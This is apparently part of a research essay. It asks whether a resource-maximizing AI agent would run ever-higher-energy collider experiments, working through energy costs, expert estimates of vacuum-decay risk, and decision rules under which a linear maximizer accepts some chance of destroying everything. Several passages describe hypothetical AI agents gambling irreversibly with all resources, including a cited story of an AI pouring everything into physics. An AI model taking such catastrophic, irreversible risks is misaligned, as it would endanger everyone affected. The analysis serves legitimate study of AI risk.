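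Searches for proton decay can probe much higher energies, and Super-Kamiokande's already bears on physics at around 10²⁵ eV. In grand unified theories, a proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the energy at which the forces unite, so reaching the Planck energy this way would require monitoring about two trillion times as much water, or roughly 3% of the Earth's oceans. That is a large amount, but not an absurd one for an agent that commands a solar system. In practice the agent would need even more, because neutrinos from cosmic rays sometimes produce signals that look like proton decay.

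The early universe was hotter than any machine could be. Most cosmologists think it began with inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves that left a swirling pattern in the oldest light in the sky. Astronomers haven't found this pattern, which in the usual models means that inflation happened at an energy scale of no more than about 1.5 × 10²⁵ eV. In 2015 Nima Arkani-Hamed and Juan Maldacena worked out how heavy particles that existed during inflation would have affected the later arrangement of galaxies. The agent could look for these traces in a map of all the galaxies it can see. But it couldn't repeat the experiment, and once the map was complete there would be no more data of that kind.

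Light from distant explosions tests one idea at the Planck energy. Some proposals for quantum gravity imply that very energetic light travels slightly more slowly than other light. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon with an energy of 3.1 × 10¹⁰ eV from an explosion over seven billion light-years away. If its speed had been reduced by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy, it would have arrived more than half a second late. It arrived less than a second after the burst began, which rules out a slowdown much larger than this, and later bursts have given stricter limits.

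Black holes can test general relativity in very strong gravity and provide evidence about extremely light particles. In 2025, a particularly clear gravitational-wave signal from a merger of two large black holes confirmed that the total area of their horizons had grown, as Hawking predicted in 1971. Quantum gravity should be negligible at the horizons of holes this big. Particles with a mass-energy of about 10⁻¹² eV would gather in a cloud around a spinning black hole and slow its spin, even if they interacted only through gravity, and no collider could detect such particles.

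Very small black holes would be more useful, though they may not exist. In its last second of evaporation, one would emit particles with energies of about 10¹³ eV, rising towards the Planck energy at the end. It would emit every kind of particle light enough for it to produce, including kinds that interact only through gravity.

| Source of data | Energy it bears on (eV) | What it takes for granted |
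|---|---|---|
| Electron's dipole moment | About 10¹³ | The new particles affect electrons and break the symmetry between past and future |
| Cosmic rays | Up to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | The incoming particle was a proton; a heavier nucleus divides its energy among its parts |
| Proton decay | About 10²⁵ | A unified force turns quarks into leptons |
| Oldest light in the sky | About 10²⁵ | Inflation happened, in one of its simpler forms |
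| Light from distant bursts | About 10²⁸ | Speed depends on energy in a simple way, and the light set out at nearly the same time |
| Last second of a small black hole | 10¹³ to 10²⁸ | Small black holes exist, near enough to observe |

Most of these measurements give less detail than a collider would. The electron's dipole moment, for instance, depends on both a new particle's mass and how strongly it interacts, so a heavy particle that interacts strongly can have the same effect as a lighter one that interacts weakly. The agent needs another measurement or a good theory to tell them apart.

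Physicists had largely worked out the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak force, from theory and lower-energy experiments before they produced one in a collider. Radioactive decay had shown them only a combination of the boson's mass and the strength of its interaction. In the 1970s, theory and neutrino experiments let them calculate the mass separately. They then converted an existing accelerator at CERN into a collider powerful enough to make W bosons, and in 1983 they found them close to the predicted mass.

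An agent could proceed in the same way. It would use precise measurements and astronomical observations to look for signs of new physics over a very wide range of energies, and build a collider only for an energy where it had reason to expect something. This makes premise 4 doubtful as a general rule, because the agent wouldn't need to build colliders for higher and higher energies without evidence of something to find. Premise 3 is more plausible. The agent can't learn which laws are true from simulation and thought alone, so it will need new data, and some particles may be detectable only in a collider. If the agent wanted to use a new short-lived particle, it would also have to learn to make it.

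### What AI has done so far

AI systems' achievements in mathematics and theoretical physics have mostly come from working out what known rules imply. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs. It found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Anyone can verify this by calculating the distances. Two months later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

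A February 2026 preprint about gluons is closer to fundamental physics. Four physicists at universities and research institutes, working with OpenAI, found that a kind of gluon collision textbooks had treated as impossible can happen under special conditions. The physicists worked out the simplest cases by hand, and the model GPT-5.2 suggested a general formula. OpenAI says another version of the model then proved it in about twelve hours. Other physicists can check the formula from the published argument. The formula follows from equations that are over fifty years old and is not evidence about whether those equations are true.

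Other claims turned out to be wrong when checked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, explained that the model had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about. Finding such solutions is still useful for an agent that wants to learn as much as possible from existing work.

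The physicists Malone interviewed expect AI to do more of their work. Admir Greljo, a theorist at the University of Basel, sees no fundamental obstacle to systems that do research entirely on their own, though he says they may not arrive soon. He says people could check such a system by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow cares more about whether others can reproduce a result than whether they can follow how the machine reached it. None of them argued that AI would make new collisions unnecessary. Better analysis could strengthen or weaken the case for a new collider, since it would extract more information from both existing data and new collisions.

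In December 2025 the group revising Europe's strategy for particle physics recommended that CERN build a 91-kilometre ring as its next collider. It would first collide electrons with positrons at no more than about 3.7 × 10¹¹ eV, roughly a fortieth of the Large Hadron Collider's design energy. Electrons have no known parts, so their collisions are much cleaner than proton collisions, and physicists could use them to measure the Higgs boson far more precisely. A proton collider with several times the Large Hadron Collider's energy might follow in the same tunnel decades later.

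## What higher-energy experiments would cost and risk

Premise 5 is that the expected gain from experiments at ever higher energies exceeds their cost and danger. Some particles may be detectable only in a collider, so better theory and telescopes may not be enough to find them. The cost rises steeply with energy, but physicists can estimate it. The danger is harder to estimate, and experts disagree about whether it exists at all.

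### The size of a Planck-energy collider

In *SETI at Planck Energy* (2015), the astronomer Brian Lacki considered whether an alien civilization might build a collider that reached the Planck energy, and whether we could see it from Earth. An accelerator speeds particles up with electric fields, and stronger fields allow a shorter machine. But an electric field much above 10¹⁸ volts per metre creates electron-positron pairs out of empty space, which drain the field. Lacki estimated that, at that limit, an accelerator for the Planck energy would be about 9 million kilometres long, or 13 times the Sun's radius.

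A machine made of ordinary matter would have to be far larger, because magnetic fields of about 10⁹ gauss, some 12,000 times as strong as those in the Large Hadron Collider, already deform atoms. With fields of this strength, Lacki puts the collider's width at several thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. With magnets no stronger than the Large Hadron Collider's, the ring would have a radius of about 500 light-years.

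The machine might not work, however large it is. The fields hold so much energy that a spherical accelerator would collapse into a black hole if it accelerated particles much beyond 10²⁷ eV. Charged particles also lose energy as radiation when a magnetic field bends their path, which by one calculation limits them to about 10²³ eV. Lacki saw possible ways around both limits. The fields could fill a thin tube instead of a sphere, or the accelerator could ride on a stream of matter moving at almost the speed of light, which would add to each particle's energy. Exploding stars seem to launch such streams. The builders would need two streams aimed at each other, because when a fast particle hits a stationary one, little of its energy is available for the collision.

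### The energy it would use

Even a working collider would waste nearly everything it consumed. Physicists express how likely two particles are to interact as a cross section, an area that works like the size of a target. The cross section is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres for an interaction that reveals Planck-scale physics, compared with about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres for an ordinary collision between two protons at that energy. The collider would therefore produce roughly 10⁴¹ ordinary collisions for each useful one.

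An ordinary collision uses up perhaps a tenth of a proton's energy, or about 2 × 10⁸ joules here. Multiplying this by the number of wasted collisions gives about 10⁴⁹ joules (10⁵⁶ erg, the unit Lacki used) for a single useful event. The agent would have to convert about 70 times the mass of the Sun into energy to get that much.

Lower energies need much less. The energy of each proton falls in proportion, and the target grows as the square of the distance the collision can probe, so the total follows a cubic rule:

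energy used ≈ 10⁴⁹ joules × (E / E_Planck)³

Ten times the collision energy therefore takes a thousand times as much fuel.

| Energy (eV) | Energy used for one useful event | Comparable to | Smallest size in a field of 10⁹ gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁹ joules | Burning 120 kg of petrol | 30 metres |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁴ joules | The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year | 3,000 kilometres |
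| 10²⁵ | 5 × 10³⁹ joules | Half a million years of the Sun's output | 2 astronomical units |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 10⁴⁹ joules | 70 solar masses | 3,000 astronomical units |

The rule overstates the waste at the low end of the table, because protons are smaller targets for one another at lower energies. It is otherwise optimistic, because it assumes that the new physics acts at full strength and that a proton's entire energy goes into the useful interaction. In most collisions, the colliding constituents carry only a tiny share of that energy. One event also proves very little. Lacki suggested that experimenters would want thousands, which at the Planck energy means converting tens of thousands of solar masses or more.

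### Which agents could pay for it

An agent confined to the solar system could not supply enough energy for experiments at the Planck energy. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, and one useful event would take the lifetime output of some 80,000 Suns. Even converting all of the Sun's mass to energy would supply only a seventieth of the amount needed. At 10²⁵ eV, where many physicists expect the forces to unite, a single event would use about one part in 20,000 of the Sun's lifetime output, and a thousand events would use about 5%.

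An agent that controls a galaxy would need only a small fraction of its matter to reach the Planck energy. If it can extract 59% of the energy in its fuel, as it could with accretion and black-hole spin, one event takes about 120 solar masses. The stars of the Milky Way have a combined mass of around 50 billion Suns, so a thousand events would use about two millionths of that mass. Lacki estimates that supplying the energy for one event over a million years would take the power output of a billion Suns.

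He also found that colliding neutrinos with each other would, in principle, waste much less energy, because neutrinos rarely interact and would produce far fewer unwanted collisions. The minimum energy would fall to about 4 × 10³⁸ joules per event, or 33,000 years of the Sun's output, which even a star-scale agent could spare.

In practice this saving may be out of reach. Neutrinos have no electric charge, so an accelerator can't push them, and the agent would have to make them from charged particles that decay in flight. Particles take longer to decay the faster they move, and at the Planck energy a pion, the usual source of neutrino beams, would travel about 72,000 light-years before decaying, according to figures in the same paper. Some heavier particles would decay within a fraction of a light-year, but the agent would have to make them and bring them to the Planck energy too. Lacki's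 minimum also includes only the energy lost in collisions. Protons that miss can go round the ring again, but magnets can't steer neutrinos, so nearly all of the beam's energy would escape into space.

Lacki proposed curiosity as the builders' motive. If no new particles exist below the Planck energy, a civilization that wanted to understand gravity might see no alternative to building such a collider. A resource-maximizing AI doesn't have that motive. Nobody seems to have built such a machine nearby. Colliders that used the power of a whole galaxy would emit extremely high-energy neutrinos. If these sources are long-lived and emit in all directions, existing searches imply that they are at least 100 to 300 million light-years apart on average.

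### What experts think about triggering vacuum decay

The worst danger is that a collision would start vacuum decay and destroy the whole endowment. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of physicists with relevant expertise, in which 20 of the 105 invited replied. Their mean estimate of the probability that our vacuum is only metastable (a false vacuum) was 45.6%, though the respondents fell into three groups.

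Seven of them gave between 70% and 95%, mainly because the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum if it holds at very high energies. Seven gave 10% or less. Many of these doubted that the model can be trusted so far beyond the energies at which it has been tested, and suspected that undiscovered physics makes the vacuum stable. The other six chose 50%, often to say that no number would be meaningful.

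The second question asked respondents how likely it is, assuming the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, and five answered 90% or more.

Four of those who answered zero argued that if an experiment could trigger the decay, it would already have happened, either in the extreme heat of the early universe or in some natural process since. Three thought that the necessary energy is too high or that quantum field theory rules the decay out. Two thought that an experiment could act only locally and would leave the vacuum unchanged. The five at the other extreme thought that unlimited technology could do anything physics permits. They mentioned accelerators as large as the Sun, accelerators that reach the Planck energy, and artificial black holes.

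The team reports a mean of 18.8% for this question, which is too low if its description of the answers is correct. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% would bring the mean of the 20 answers to at least 25.5%, even if the rest were all zero. The reported standard deviation of 42 percentage points is also too large for a mean of 18.8%, but it fits a mean of about 27%. Hardly anyone gave an answer near the mean, so it reflects disagreement more than a shared estimate.

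The sample has other weaknesses. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that newspapers would use the results to make existing colliders look dangerous. The team suspected that the same fear led some respondents to give lower numbers, probably without realizing it. The team's forum post, *Vacuum Decay*, reports that scientists in China couldn't open the form. It also gives a higher mean for the second question, 36.3%, among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgment highly, but this group is a small part of a small sample.

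The survey asked whether any technology could destroy everything, but the agent needs to know how likely one particular collision is to do so. Someone who answers 95% to the survey might still consider an ordinary collider perfectly safe at any energy.

### How a collision might do it

The essay *Destroying the universe* looks at the mechanisms one by one. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field is much stronger in the lower-energy state than it is now. To start the decay, someone would have to raise the field to that strength throughout a region that is tiny but large enough for the bubble to grow. This would take less than a kilojoule, the energy needed to lift an adult about a metre and a half.

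To trigger vacuum decay, a great many Higgs bosons would have to converge from all sides as a single, perfectly coordinated wave. Collisions between two particles almost never produce such a wave, and the probability stays exponentially small even at higher energies. A fireball of many particles is too disorderly to make one likely, and the calculated rate of decay is exponentially small at every temperature. If this is correct, an agent could go to much higher energies without much risk from the Higgs field, as long as it didn't try to build the wave.

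Some of these tests have already happened in nature. Cosmic rays must have collided head-on somewhere in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and the essay puts the most energetic of these collisions close to the energy at which the Higgs field becomes unstable, around 10²⁰ eV. Our survival alone is slightly weak evidence that such collisions are safe, since nobody would be here to observe the alternative. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's formation date. If such catastrophes were common, most planets with observers would have formed earlier than ours did. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

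The early universe is weaker evidence of safety than the four respondents supposed. Firm evidence of its temperature extends only to a few million electronvolts, far below the energies in question, although most physicists assume that it was once extremely hot. Neither cosmic rays nor a hot early universe would have reproduced the conditions of a carefully engineered collision of many particles.

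Two particles that collided at or above the Planck energy might form a tiny black hole. Some physicists have calculated that tiny black holes would make the vacuum decay around them, much as a scratch in a glass helps bubbles form in a fizzy drink. Others find that the decay would remain exponentially rare. *Destroying the universe* gives a 20% chance that the first group is right and a 70% chance that the Higgs field allows decay. Together, these imply a 14% chance that a suitable black hole would destroy everything within reach. The figures are one person's guesses, and the essay leaves open whether a collision at the Planck energy would make a suitable black hole. But they suggest that the danger may be negligible over most of the energy range and then become serious near the top.

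### A rule for experiments that might be fatal

The agent can weigh all of this by adding a chance of ruin to the calculation of what information is worth. Let 1 stand for what it gets from its endowment without the experiment. The experiment destroys everything with probability p. If the agent survives, there is a probability q that it learns something that raises its output by a fraction g, and otherwise its output stays at 1. The expected result is

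(1 − p)(1 + qg)

A linear maximizer, which values every unit of resources equally, should run the experiment when this is greater than 1. That is the same as

p < qg / (1 + qg)

With a 1% chance of success and a 10% gain, qg is 0.001, so the agent accepts up to about a one in a thousand chance of losing everything. As a linear maximizer, it counts that loss as only ten times as bad as a 10% gain is good. People would find that risk reckless for an experiment that could end their universe.

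The gain g includes only what the experiment adds, so it excludes better chips and black-hole power plants, which the agent can build without the experiment. The table uses two gains from earlier sections and one that has no basis in known physics.

| Chance of success, q | Gain, g | Largest danger the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7, from perfect conversion of ordinary matter | 1 in 144 |
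| 1 in a million | 0.7 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 19, from reaching the whole visible universe | 1 in 53,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 999 in 1,000 |

An experiment with a 14% chance of destroying everything would be worth running only if qg exceeded 0.16. If success gave the agent perfect conversion, it would need a 23% chance of succeeding, far more than anyone has reason to expect from a collider. If success gave it the whole visible universe, a chance of a little under 1% would be enough.

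The last row of the table shows how an enormous hypothetical prize can outweigh every other consideration. The short story *An AGI's Repugnant Physics Experiment* describes an AI that sees a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe and devotes all the resources it can reach to improving its knowledge of physics. A comment on the story mentions a talk in which Anna Salamon gave a reason for such an AI to be more careful: its chance of making the discovery may not be proportional to the share of the universe it controls. If half the universe would do nearly as well as all of it, an AI that held half would have little reason to risk it for an even chance of getting the rest.

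### Adding the cost

If the experiment uses up a fraction c of the endowment, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 + qg) > 1

When all the quantities are small, this is roughly p + c < qg, so cost and danger draw on the same budget.

The star-scale agent, again with a 1% chance of a 10% gain, has a budget of 0.001. A thousand useful events at 10²⁵ eV would use about 0.05 of its resources, fifty times that budget, so it should refuse even if the experiment is perfectly safe. A single event would use only 0.00005 and leave nearly the whole budget for risk, but the agent might not learn anything from it. A galaxy-scale agent can run a thousand events at the Planck energy with about 0.000002 of its resources, so its decision depends almost entirely on p.

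Premise 5 therefore tends to fail for different reasons at different scales. While the agent is small, the highest energies take too much fuel. Once it is large enough to reach them, it also has far more to lose. For a linear maximizer, however, the size of the endowment cancels out of the rule, so a one-in-ten-thousand danger is as acceptable with ten billion galaxies as with one.

### Running one experiment after another

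An agent that accepts a gamble once may accept it again. Suppose each experiment has a one-in-2,000 chance of destroying everything and otherwise raises expected output by one part in a thousand. Each experiment passes the test. After 10,000 experiments, expected output is nearly 150 times its starting level, but the chance that the agent still exists is only about 0.7%. The average is high because output is enormous in the few cases where the agent survives, so the linear maximizer would keep running experiments.

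This can continue only if the gains can keep multiplying, and for energy they can't. From 59% of the energy in ordinary matter, the agent can improve by a factor of 1.7 at most. If P is the total danger of all the experiments together, they are worth running only if

(1 − P) × 1.7 > 1

so P has to stay below 41%, even if the agent is sure to reach perfect conversion in the end. As it gets closer to the limit, the budget for further danger shrinks towards zero. A ceiling on the gain thus works as a ceiling on the risk. Only the more speculative prizes, such as faster-than-light travel, could keep the series going after that.

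### Agents that would refuse

The rule changes if the agent doesn't value every unit equally. An agent with a bounded goal, like the AI that wants 32 paperclips, can replace g with the proportional rise in how well its goal is met. If its goal is already 99.9% met, g is at most about 0.001, however many resources the experiment could yield. With a 1% chance of success, it should then accept a danger of at most one in 100,000.

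Some agents that always want more would also refuse. Suppose an agent values its resources by their logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. It fits this report's definition of a resource-maximizing AI. But the logarithm falls without limit as resources approach zero, so total destruction is infinitely bad, and no finite gain can make up for even the smallest chance of it. An agent that followed this value function strictly could hardly do anything, because every act carries some chance of ruin. Its designers would probably give it a value function that stays finite at zero resources, and then it would accept a small chance of destruction in exchange for a large gain.

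The argument for dangerous experiments assumes that the agent always wants more resources and that its utility is linear in them, or close to it. Without the second assumption, the agent could always want more and still be unwilling to gamble.

### What waiting costs

The agent can usually postpone the experiment while it looks for safer ways to learn the same thing, or for evidence about the danger. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilization that delays its departure into space loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year.

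The figure follows from the size of the reachable region, which is now a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. If we leave out the expansion of space, its edge is moving inwards past the galaxies at about one light-year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast, in proportion, as its radius, so the region loses 3 / 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion, which is still about three galaxies.

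The agent would therefore lose about one part in five million (2 × 10⁻⁷) of its endowment by waiting a thousand years. If study during that time lowered the danger from one in 2,000 to one in 2,500, it would save an expected 10⁻⁴ of the endowment, 500 times the loss. A reduction of one in a million would justify a wait of up to about 5,000 years, and a reduction of one in a billion would justify five years. Once the danger was below 2 × 10⁻⁷, another thousand years of safety work could not make up for the delay, though a better design might still improve the chance of success.

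Even this exaggerates the loss, because Ord was describing a delay in launching the probes. The agent can send them now and postpone only the collider. It then loses no galaxies, unless the experiment would have shown it how to travel faster. Otherwise it loses only the fuel it wastes by running its present power plants for another thousand years, and an agent that plans to make its fuel last for trillions of years would use very little in that time.

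Ord also assumes in his figures that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it doesn't, the agent has even less reason to hurry.

An impatient agent reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose it discounts the future at 0.1% a year, and the experiment has an expected gain of 0.001 and an expected loss of 0.0005. Running it now is worth the difference, 0.0005. A thousand years of study might cut the expected loss to a tenth, raising the difference to 0.00095, but a benefit that far off is worth only 0.00035 today, so the agent runs the more dangerous version now.

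A patient agent would probably gain a lot by delaying higher-energy experiments. *Destroying the universe* notes that theorists should be able to settle whether tiny black holes make the vacuum decay without any experiment, and that better measurements of the top quark's mass would help show whether the Standard Model's vacuum is metastable. A collider not much more powerful than today's could make those measurements. So the agent would have a reason to run a modest, safe experiment first, to learn whether a much larger one would be fatal.

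### Whether distance would help

Running the experiment in a remote galaxy would give little protection, even to an agent with billions of galaxies. The front of a vacuum decay travels at nearly the speed of light, about as fast as news of a success would, so it could reach almost any galaxy near enough to benefit from the result.

In the far future, the agent could at least limit the damage from a disaster. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut every group of galaxies off from all the others. A disaster would then destroy only the group that ran the experiment, but a discovery would also be usable only there. Our group has 55 of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are reachable today.

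A linear maximizer's decision doesn't change, because the gain and the loss shrink together. An agent that feared total ruin would find the gamble much more acceptable, since it could let a few groups take the risk without exposing the rest. It would have to instruct those groups before they lost contact, and it would never find out what happened to them.

### Explorers and traps

Under the rule, the agent stops when the expected gain is too small. Some learning agents that computer scientists have studied can't follow this rule because they are designed never to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

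After each action, their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from the environment. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a weak demand, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap satisfies it when nothing it could do from there would be better.

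The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads towards near-maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose recognizable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

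The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries a course of action a hundred times and then gives up. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen so far, but in that environment the 101st attempt leads to heaven. The agent must do well there too, so it can't give up. It therefore repeats every course of action without end, as long as the circumstances for it keep recurring. If one of these has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

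One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The reasoning behind "ever higher" in premise 4 is very similar, and an agent can apply it again after every collider that finds nothing.

A resource-maximizing AI doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, isn't, and Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how such an agent may stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

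At the first step, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will never produce a reward has risen to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again. An agent that treated each failed collider as evidence that the next would fail would behave the same way, unless it expected the potential reward to grow at least as fast as the probability of success fell.

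The theorem also assumes unlimited time and a danger that keeps coming back. An agent with a finite endowment can run only finitely many experiments, and if our vacuum is stable, no number of collisions will make it decay. So the theorem rules out one justification for endless experiments, the insistence on eventually learning the best policy in every possible world, but it doesn't imply that an AI that values physics knowledge would destroy itself.

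Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and that defers to the mentor less often as it learns. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. A superintelligent singleton would have trouble finding a mentor, because nobody else would know better than it did whether a new collider was safe.

### An agent that trusts the simplest theory

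All of this assumes that the agent's estimate of p is sensible. Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and designers might build the same preference into an AI. Suppose two theories explain everything that happens in nature equally well, but the more complicated one also predicts that a certain collision, which never occurs naturally, would destroy the vacuum. An agent that preferred the simpler theory and acted only on it would set p to zero and run the experiment.

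An agent that reasons with probabilities would keep the complicated theory but give it a low probability. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the dangerous theory is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the simple theory's probability, so p is about one in a million. That is below a risk budget of one in a thousand, so the agent runs the experiment even though it has noticed the danger. If the complicated theory is true, the outcome is the same as if the agent had never considered that theory.

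In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that any very small estimate of danger is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If a calculation puts the danger at 10⁻²⁰, but has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the experiment would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, the overall probability of disaster is about 10⁻⁹. More careful physics can reduce the chance of a mistake, which gives a patient agent another reason to wait.

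A preference for simpler theories would make the agent more careful about vacuum decay, the danger physicists discuss most. The Standard Model, extended to high energies with nothing added, predicts that our vacuum is metastable. Respondents who thought the vacuum was stable mostly expected new physics to make it so, and an agent that preferred the simplest theory would want evidence of that physics before relying on it.
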